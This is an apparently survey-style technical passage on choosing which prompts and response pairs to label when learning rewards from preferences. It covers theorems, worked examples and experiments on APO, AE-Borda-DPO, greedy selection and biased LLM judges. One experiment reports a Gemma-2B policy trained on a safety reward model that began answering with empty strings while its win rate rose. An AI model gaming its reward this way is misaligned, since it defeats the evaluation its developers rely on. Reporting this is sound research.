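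Linear programming can also produce a correct ranking without the second collection. By the end of step 4, the algorithm has decided the sign of every pair, and with high probability all these signs are right. If they are, the true weights satisfy all of them, so linear programming can find a weight vector that does too. That vector ranks the whole pool correctly, although its reward differences may have the wrong sizes.

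### How close the algorithm is to optimal

By Theorem 2, the number of labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

ρ* + κ*d²,

apart from logarithms. The published formula has four terms, and the second part of this expression covers the warm-up, the condition on squared widths and the rounding of shares to whole labels. The count leaves out the final collection, which at most doubles the labels from the main rounds. The pool size N enters directly only through logarithms.

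Theorem 4 is a lower bound for every algorithm that meets the ranking goal. It considers all the alternative weight vectors that would reverse the order of at least one pair. Labels have to distinguish θ* from each of these, so the expected number of labels is at least

log(1/(2.4δ)) · min over π of max over θ of 1/(Σ π(z)·KL_z(θ*, θ)),

where θ ranges over the alternatives and KL_z is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a label on pair z.

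This expression doesn't contain ρ*, so Zhao and Jun connect the two in an appendix. If no true reward difference in the pool exceeds B, the lower bound is at least

8σ′(B)·ρ*·log(1/(2.4δ)).

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Fix a design π and a pair z. The smallest change to θ* that makes z a tie, measured by H(π), has squared length (z·θ*)²/(zᵀH(π)⁻¹z). This is 1/R, where R is the ratio inside the definition of ρ*.
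2. Every weight in H(π) is at least σ′(B). With the bound of Δ²/8 from the earlier lower-bound proof, the average divergence per label is therefore at most 1/(8σ′(B)R).
3. A change slightly larger than this reverses the order of the pair, so the reciprocal, 8σ′(B)R, is a lower limit for this design. Taking the worst pair and the best design turns R into ρ*.

The factor 8σ′(B) is about 1.6 for B = 1, 0.05 for B = 5 and 0.0004 for B = 10. The main term of Theorem 2 therefore matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms when reward differences are at most 1. At B = 10, they could differ by a further factor of several thousand. The word "nearly" in the paper's title depends on rewards being moderate and on ρ* being larger than κ*d².

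### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a much simpler rule. In each round, it finds how far the interval for each pair would have to shrink before it no longer contained zero, and asks about the pair where this distance is largest. The distance equals

half-width − |z·θ̂|.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width | Interval | Half-width minus absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
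| P | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 to 1.2 | 0.6 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

The greedy rule chooses pair Q. The width rule would choose P, whose order is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, a common heuristic that picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, would choose R, where less uncertainty remains for another label to reduce.

The heuristic that Zhao and Jun present as new is about twenty years old for numerical measurements. Mason and colleagues credit Bryan and colleagues (2005) with the "straddle" heuristic, which applies the same formula around a threshold. Its usual form multiplies the standard deviation by 1.96, according to *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), whereas the multiplier in Zhao and Jun's confidence bound is about 6.9 for 100 pairs and δ = 0.05. A large multiplier makes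 the greedy rule behave like the width rule for longer, and a small one makes it behave like uncertainty sampling. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) draws the multiplier at random in each round, so that it doesn't have to grow with the number of rounds or candidates.

Theorem 2 covers the elimination algorithm but not the greedy rule. The greedy rule uses a confidence bound that doesn't hold for its data, because each label influences the next choice of pair. It also selects only undecided pairs while any remain, so unlike the elimination algorithm, it can't select a settled pair that would be more informative.

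### Ninety-nine clear pairs and one near-tie

The only theorem about the greedy rule, Theorem 5, concerns one family of examples. There are d pairs whose feature differences are orthogonal and have length 1, so a label on one pair gives no information about the others. The reward difference is 1 on all of them except the last, where it is a small number ε. Ranking all the pairs takes on the order of

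- d/ε² labels under the width rule,
- d + 1/ε² labels under the greedy rule.

For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, before constants and logarithms.

A pair with difference Δ needs about 1/Δ² labels, which is a few for a clear pair and about a hundred for the near-tie. The width rule holds all the widths roughly equal, so it keeps labelling the 99 clear pairs until the near-tie is settled too. The greedy rule stops labelling each clear pair once its interval excludes zero.

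Uniform prompt sampling also needs about d/ε² labels here, because one label in a hundred goes to the near-tie. The table compares the ratio that defines ρ* for three ways of dividing the labels. The number of labels needed for a given level of confidence is proportional to this ratio.

| Division of labels | Share for the near-tie | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal design | 44% | 900 |
| Uniform | 1% | 40,100 |
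| Width rule | 0.8% | 50,800 |

Choosing prompts by width takes about 27% more labels than random draws in this pool. Because of the weights in H, the width rule gives each clear pair more labels than the near-tie, even though the near-tie needs more labels to rank. The candidate rule avoids this waste, as the greedy rule does, because when a prompt has two responses, both remain candidates exactly as long as the interval contains zero. The saving comes from no longer labeling pairs whose order is settled, and it doesn't require subtracting the estimated difference.

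The published proof has a gap because it uses the confidence bound without checking the condition on squared widths. Since γ grows with d, the condition would require about d labels on each of the d pairs, which raises the greedy rule's total to d² + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is no better than d/ε². Because the pairs are orthogonal, one can repair the proof by treating the pool as d separate problems with one feature each. The number of labels the condition requires per pair then grows only with log d. The greedy rule also needs the bound to hold for every possible number of labels on a pair, which adds another logarithm.

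The elimination algorithm doesn't get this repair automatically. Theorem 2 bounds its total by order d² + 1/ε² on this pool, which proves an advantage over the width rule only for closer ties. At ε = 0.01, for example, d/ε² is a million and d² + 1/ε² is 20,000.

### Is the near-tie worth the labels?

If the learner ranks the last pair wrongly, the policy loses 0.1 on one prompt out of a hundred, so its average gap is 0.001. The ideal design uses nearly half of its labels to prevent that loss.

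We can compare the two goals by taking a majority vote on each pair. For a 0.05% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 72 labels on a clear pair and about 6,100 on the near-tie. Ranking all 100 pairs correctly with probability 95% therefore takes about 13,200 labels if each pair gets only the number it requires, and about 610,000 if every pair gets the same number. For a developer who cares about lost reward, 72 labels on every pair, or 7,200 in total, are enough to rank the clear pairs reliably. The vote on the near-tie is then wrong about a third of the time, for an expected loss of roughly 0.03. Leaving out the near-tie would save only 72 labels, so uniform sampling is close to the best allocation for this goal.

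The learner doesn't have to know which pair is the near-tie. After n labels on a pair, the expected loss from following the majority is at most about 0.34/√n, whatever the reward difference. A smaller difference makes a mistake more likely but also reduces the loss from it. With 400 labels on a pair, the expected loss is at most about 0.017.

A tolerance brings the two goals closer together. Mason and colleagues replace the squared distance from the threshold with

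max{distance², τ²},

so that their algorithm can stop without classifying points closer than τ. In the pool of 100 pairs, the ideal design needs 44 times fewer labels than uniform sampling when τ is zero. With τ = 0.5 the factor is about three, and with τ = 1 it disappears. A developer who mainly wants a good policy would set τ to the largest reward loss that doesn't matter.

The objection to width partly holds under this test. Labels on a pair whose order is certain don't improve the choice between its two responses under either goal, and APO collects many such labels. But a learner that minimizes lost reward should also ignore some pairs whose order is uncertain, which a learner with the ranking goal must not do.

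### Experiments with real and synthetic preferences

In Appendix C, Zhao and Jun test the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a public collection of human comparisons. They computed features with a fixed language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and fitted only a linear reward on top. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test pairs. There were five baselines:

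- random sampling,
- uncertainty sampling,
- selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in shuffled order and takes the first whose lower bound is below a threshold such as 0.1,
- APO's width rule,
- D-optimal design, which picks the pair that most increases the determinant of H.

The greedy rule ranked held-out pairs more accurately than all five. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. An earlier version of the paper includes two more datasets. On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, the greedy rule was again the most accurate throughout. On Nectar, it was clearly ahead at the start, but uncertainty sampling later matched it.

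Each pair in these datasets has one recorded answer, so asking about it again would return the same answer. The saving in the orthogonal example came from putting thousands of labels on one near-tie, and that isn't possible with such data. Any benefit from the greedy rule here must have come from how it spread single labels over different pairs.

A second test is closer to measuring lost reward. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and each trained reward model selected the response it scored highest. Two larger public reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then scored the selected responses. Zhao and Jun report the greedy rule's extra score as a percentage of the baseline's gain over selecting a response at random. If a baseline gained 1.0 point over random selection and the greedy rule gained 1.1, the improvement would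 be 10%. The greedy rule scored higher than every baseline, including random sampling, with both scoring models and at all three label budgets. Its lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Because the scores come from reward models, the test measures agreement with those models and does not directly measure agreement with people.

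Zhao and Jun tested the elimination algorithm only on synthetic data, with 100 pairs and 15 features. Sixty pairs were easy, with feature differences of length 1 and reward differences between 0.61 and 1. The other 40 had feature differences of length 0.15 and reward differences between about 0.045 and 0.09, and they shared one extra direction. Zhao and Jun counted the pairs whose estimated difference was larger than the half-width of its interval. The elimination algorithm had more such pairs than any of the five baselines at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it concentrated on the hard pairs and left the intervals for many easy ones wide.

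The version they ran differs a good deal from the one in Theorem 2. It used 75 labels for the warm-up, although the formula requires millions, and it fitted the reward to all the labels without collecting a second set. The count also measures what the algorithm is designed to achieve, since a pair scores only when its interval excludes zero, even if a learner with wider intervals would have ranked it correctly. The hard pairs made up 40% of the score, although ranking any one of them wrongly would lower the reward by less than 0.1.

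## Tests on language models and with biased judges

Zhao and Jun tested their rule without training the language model itself. Mehta et al. and Das et al. trained language models on the labels their algorithms chose. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters and most are much smaller, so these are early results. The theorems bound the loss on the worst prompt, but the tests on language models all measure averages over prompts.

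### AE-Borda with dropout instead of confidence intervals

AE-Borda needs upper and lower bounds on how often each response would win. In the theorem these come from kernel regression. AE-Borda-DPO, the version for language models, uses dropout, a technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units. The algorithm runs the same text through the model several times with different units off, and takes the spread in the resulting log-probabilities as its measure of uncertainty. (The published formula for the standard deviation doesn't subtract the mean, which is presumably a misprint.)

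Log-probabilities can stand in for rewards here because the algorithm trains by direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, it treats

γ log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x))

as the reward of response a, where π₀ is the model before preference training and γ is a constant. A response therefore has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

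In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, each round applies AE-Borda's selection rule to a new random sample of 96 prompts and keeps the 32 that rank highest. The current model generates the candidate responses. The opposing response is still random, but it is sampled from the original model instead of from all possible responses. The bounds are estimated with dropout, which doesn't guarantee that they contain the true value.

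The rule is also more restricted than in the theorem, because it keeps a third of a random draw instead of searching the whole pool. It can therefore select a prompt for labeling at most three times as often as uniform sampling would. If only one prompt in a pool of 10,000 were informative, the algorithm would select it about once every 3,300 labels, compared with once every 10,000 for uniform sampling.

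Mehta and colleagues checked the dropout estimates on 20,560 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The log-probabilities varied most for wrong answers. They varied less for correct answers, provided the model gave an answer at all. They conclude that the estimates are "somewhat meaningful". However, the check only relates the estimates to whether the model knows a fact. It doesn't test whether they show which reward differences the labels have left uncertain, which is what AE-Borda needs.

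The main experiments covered eight combinations of model and dataset:

- GPT-2 on all four datasets,
- Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and on *Jeopardy!*,
- Llama-3-8B on the Stanford Human Preferences data, which consists of Reddit posts and comments, and on 28,000 requests for haikus.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels. A larger model, GPT-4o, then compared each of the trained policy's responses with the original model's, in both orders, to measure how often the trained policy won. The baseline, Uniform-DPO, drew both prompts and responses at random.

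AE-Borda-DPO had the higher win rate, especially later in training. Mehta and colleagues claim gains of more than 13% over the baselines when labels are limited, but they don't tie that figure to a particular model or dataset. They warn that the results are noisy, with high standard errors, because they lacked the resources to run many random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in one training run, so repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance.

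Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that choosing prompts helps, because AE-Borda-DPO also chooses responses. The synthetic test of AE-Borda included a baseline that drew prompts at random and still picked the optimistic response, but the language-model tests have no such baseline.

On *Jeopardy!*, the model was meant to abstain when it would otherwise answer wrongly. The labels favored a correct answer over an empty one, and an empty answer over a wrong one. AE-Borda-DPO learned to abstain on such questions more often than the baseline, but both rarely abstained. Neither method improved the overall win rate much.

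A second version, AE-DPO, uses bounds on the reward itself to select from existing pairs of responses. Mehta and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 100,000 comparisons. They also tested a baseline that selects the prompts whose log-probabilities vary most. AE-DPO did better than both this baseline and random selection late in training, though the experiment again used few seeds. Its bounds add up the uncertainty of every token (a word or part of a word), so long responses tend to have wide intervals, and some prompts may look uncertain only because their answers are long.

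### APO on film reviews and dialogues

The tests of APO are closer to the theory. They use its batch rule, which selects the pairs with the largest width under the unweighted matrix V, computed from a language model's features. Each pool is a fixed list with one pair per prompt, so choosing a pair is the same as choosing a prompt. The baseline picks pairs from the same list at random.

In the first test, GPT-2 had to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled 5,000 pairs of continuations by marking the more positive one as better, so the labels had no noise. Das and colleagues measured the share of 2,000 held-out pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly. The reward learned from 250 labels chosen by APO (5% of the pool) ranked more pairs correctly than the reward learned from 2,000 labels chosen at random (40%).

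They then used reinforcement learning to train two policies, one on APO's reward from 500 labels and the other on the random baseline's best reward, which used 2,000 labels. APO's policy won 60% of the comparisons with the baseline's policy. In a separate comparison against the original model, APO had a higher win rate than AE-DPO and random selection.

The eightfold saving is larger than the theory would suggest, but 250 labels are too few for the theory's guarantee to hold with 768 features, so the theory neither predicts the saving nor rules it out. For N pairs and d features, uniform sampling needs at most N/d times as many labels as an optimal design to get the same guarantee. GPT-2 has at least 768 features, so for 5,000 pairs that ratio is at most about 6.5, even for the worst comparison in the pool. The test measured the saving in average accuracy, where the theory gives the least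 reason to expect one.

The second test used Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's data. Each dialogue has a pair of responses, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters scored both, and Das and colleagues sorted the pairs into groups by the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. From these groups they built a pool of 8,000 pairs, with extra pairs whose scores were nearly equal.

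| Lead of the chosen response | Pairs available | Pairs in the pool | Expected in 2,000 random draws from the available pairs | Expected in 2,000 random draws from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | about 7,500 | 4,500 | 870 | 1,125 |
| 1 to 3 | about 6,500 | 2,500 | 750 | 625 |
| More than 3 | about 3,300 | 1,000 | 380 | 250 |

Das and colleagues say that this pool is meant to show the importance of careful selection, and that random sampling is more likely to do badly on it. The random baseline gets about a third fewer clear pairs from this pool than it would from the available data in its original mix. It would need about 30% more labels than with the original mix if near-ties gave no information, and about 50% more if only the clearest pairs were useful.

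Near-ties can still be informative. The uninformative ones are pairs of responses with almost the same features, which the width rule avoids. The added near-ties may therefore have hurt the random baseline while doing little harm to APO.

APO's reward was more accurate than the baseline's at the tested budgets of up to 4,000 labels. Das and colleagues then trained policies on rewards learned from 2,000 labels, and APO's policy again won 60% of comparisons, this time on 2,000 test prompts. The judge was the same reward model that had sorted the pairs. The standard error from the choice of prompts is only about one percentage point, but two training runs of the same method can differ by far more than that, and Das and colleagues don't report how many runs they did.

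### A random baseline that is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on four newer models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Every setting used three seeds. Training used online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses at each step and a judge labels selected pairs. The prompts came from Anthropic's data on harmlessness and helpfulness and from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.

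Their selection rule follows a method that Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. It picks the prompts for which the policy's own responses have the lowest average log-probability, meaning the policy could give many different responses. Among the responses to those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward.

This is quite different from the width rule, because a request for a poem allows many different responses even if the reward is already well known. A large estimated difference often means the order of the pair is already settled, so the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun would tend to avoid such pairs. The experiment therefore tests whether one popular kind of active selection beats random selection, but it does not test APO's rule.

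Random selection had a higher average win rate against the original model than active selection did in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and a lower one in the other 10. It had the higher rate in all six comparisons judged by models from the GPT-5 family. The table shows the means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Task | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
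|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% ± 2.9 | 78.5% ± 5.2 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% ± 2.2 | 65.1% ± 3.1 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% ± 1.3 | 49.1% ± 1.5 |

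Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model's own responses are already varied and informative, so a random sample of them is good enough. A poor selection rule would explain the results equally well. The gap in the second row is 19 points, with a standard deviation of about one point, which looks more like harm from the selected pairs than like two equally good samples.

They also measured general ability on seven standard benchmarks, and some of the win rates proved misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B learned from Beaver, a reward model for safety. Its responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 it answered all 16 test prompts with an empty string. Its win rate still rose above 70%. The published tests of AE-Borda-DPO and APO include no such check on general ability.

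Active selection sometimes prevented this kind of collapse. With Gemma-2B and Beaver, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection (standard deviation 15.9) and didn't fall under active selection. The random-selection figures would fit one run in three losing about 28 points and the other two almost none. But with Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa on UltraFeedback, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points under active selection and rose by 1.1 under random selection.

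Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues count this twentyfold overhead against active selection. The overhead matters most when another model supplies cheap labels. If people do the labelling, three extra minutes on one processor may cost less than a batch of labels, and the overhead would be acceptable if active selection reduced the number of labels needed. Oh and colleagues found little evidence that it did. They tested one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, and they leave open what would happen with larger models.

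### How selection reweights a judge's errors

AE-Borda-DPO and the policies of Oh and colleagues learned from the labels of other models, and in most of these tests a model also judged the results. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is risky when an algorithm chooses the comparisons, because a judge's errors may balance out over the whole pool but not over the part the algorithm selects.

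Suppose people prefer the first response in a comparison with probability p, and the judge prefers it with probability q. The judge's error is δ = q − p. When we fit a reward to the judge's labels, each error pushes the estimate along the feature difference z, so the total push is the average of δz over the labelled comparisons. Let b₀ be that average under a reference distribution, such as uniform sampling, and let ω be how many times as often the algorithm labels a comparison as the reference distribution would. The average over the selected comparisons is then

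b = b₀ + E[(ω − 1)·δ·z],

where E is the average under the reference distribution. The second term is the effect of selection. It can be large even if b₀ is zero. It can also cancel part of b₀, so selection sometimes reduces the distortion.

With unlimited labels, the fitted weights differ from the true ones by H⁻¹b, where H is the average of σ′zzᵀ over the selected comparisons. In H, σ′ is averaged along the line between the true and the fitted weights.

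An example needs only two prompts and one feature. The true weight is 0.2, so people slightly prefer the first response to each prompt.

| Prompt | z | People prefer the first response | Judge prefers the first response | Error δ | δ·z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 60% | 45% | −0.15 | −0.30 |

Under uniform sampling the two products cancel. The fitted weight is exactly 0.2, and the policy picks the right response to both prompts, even though the judge is wrong about prompt 2.

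The width rule selects only prompt 2 for labeling, because with one feature the comparison with the larger z always has the larger width. An optimal design does the same. The judge picks the first response 45% of the time, so the fitted reward difference is −0.21 and the fitted weight is −0.10. The policy now picks the worse response to both prompts, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this.

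In the formula, ω is 0 for prompt 1 and 2 for prompt 2, so b = 0 + ½(−0.30) + ½(−0.30) = −0.30. H is about 0.99, which gives the shift from 0.2 to −0.10.

Developers sometimes calibrate a judge against human labels, but that doesn't solve the problem. Among comparisons where a calibrated judge gives the first response a 70% chance, people prefer that response 70% of the time on average, but the rate could be 80% for half of them and 60% for the other half. A rule that selects mostly from one half then collects errors in one direction. Du and colleagues add that calibration doesn't even make b₀ zero, because calibration ignores the feature differences.

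The same arithmetic applies to human labels when the reward isn't truly linear. Uniform sampling finds the linear reward whose errors balance over the whole pool, while a width rule balances them over only the prompts it selects. The reward found by a width rule may therefore do worse on the average prompt, even with unlimited labels. This may help explain why uniform sampling was so hard to beat in the early experiments of Char and colleagues.

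### Estimating the bias along with the reward

Du and colleagues propose to estimate the judge's bias and the human reward together. They assume that the log-odds of the judge preferring the first response are

z·θ + u·a.

The vector u holds features of the comparison that tend to make this judge deviate from people, such as the difference in length between the two responses, and a holds the unknown strengths of their effects. Human labels depend only on z·θ. The developer collects some labels from people and many from the judge, then fits θ and a to all of them.

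Estimating a uses up some of the information in the labels. What remains for θ is

A − C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ.

A is the information about θ that the labels would provide if a were known, D is the information about a, and C measures how much the two overlap. In the extreme case where u equals z, the judge's labels provide information only about the sum θ + a, so they add nothing to what the human labels provide about θ.

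Their selection method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), chooses the comparisons that make

Φ = ½ trace(G·(A − C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ)⁻¹)

as small as possible. The matrix G gives more weight to errors in θ that change the policy's responses. Like ODPO, NAOD calculates the allocation with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm before it sees any of the new labels.

Suppose the developer in the two-prompt example knows the pattern of the judge's bias but not its strength. In log-odds, the bias raises the first response to prompt 1 about 2.5 times as much as it lowers the first response to prompt 2. Labels on both prompts then give two equations for two unknowns, the weight and the bias's strength, and solving them gives the true weight of 0.2. The width rule labels only prompt 2, which gives one equation, so it still can't recover the weight. Even without human labels, NAOD would send about 35% of the judge's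 labels to prompt 1 and the rest to prompt 2.

The guarantee applies to the shortfall in average reward minus a penalty for leaving a reference policy, so it doesn't limit the shortfall on the worst prompt. The paper's Theorem 4.1 assumes that u is fixed and describes the judge correctly. When the number of judge labels, n, is large, no estimator can keep the expected shortfall below about Φ/n for all parameters near the true ones. The estimator of Du and colleagues achieves this limit if the number of human labels grows in proportion to n. Because the result is asymptotic, it doesn't show how many labels are enough in practice.

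In practice the developer has to learn u from m earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. The expected shortfall then becomes about

Φ/n + c/m,

where c depends on the errors in u and on the selected comparisons. In one simulated problem, Φ is 50/49 and c is 25/98, so with a quarter as many earlier comparisons as new labels, the errors in u double the shortfall. They can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In another simulation, NAOD did worse than a design that ignored the information lost to estimating the bias when m was small. The two were about equal at m = n, and NAOD was ahead at m = 2n.

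### Selecting comparisons from Chatbot Arena

Du and colleagues then used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. They had 49,635 comparisons with both human votes and the verdicts of 17 judge models. They tested budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated every setting on 15 random splits of the data. They learned each judge's bias from 8,575 other comparisons. All the selection methods used the same final estimator, so any difference in results came from which comparisons each method chose.

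| Method | Shortfall (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Design that ignores the cost of estimating the bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced the shortfall by 29% relative to the design that doesn't account for having to estimate the bias, and by 19% relative to D-optimal design. It beat the first design in 14 of the 15 splits and D-optimal design in 12. Its lead over the first design shrank as the number of judge labels grew, and tended to be larger for judges whose bias overlapped more with the reward.

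The comparison between D-optimal design and random selection is more relevant to choosing prompts in general. D-optimal design, which is closely related to the width rule, had half the shortfall of random selection. Selecting by entropy, a more common measure of uncertainty, led to nearly three times the shortfall of random selection.

These gains are hard to see in the predictions of human choices. Random selection predicted them slightly better than D-optimal design did, and NAOD beat random selection by only 0.05 percentage points. The shortfall is measured against a reward fitted to other human labels, because nobody knows the true reward. The test also used just two reward features for each judge and trained no language model. With so few features, a random sample covers every direction fairly quickly, so the test is weak evidence about selection in a model with hundreds of features.
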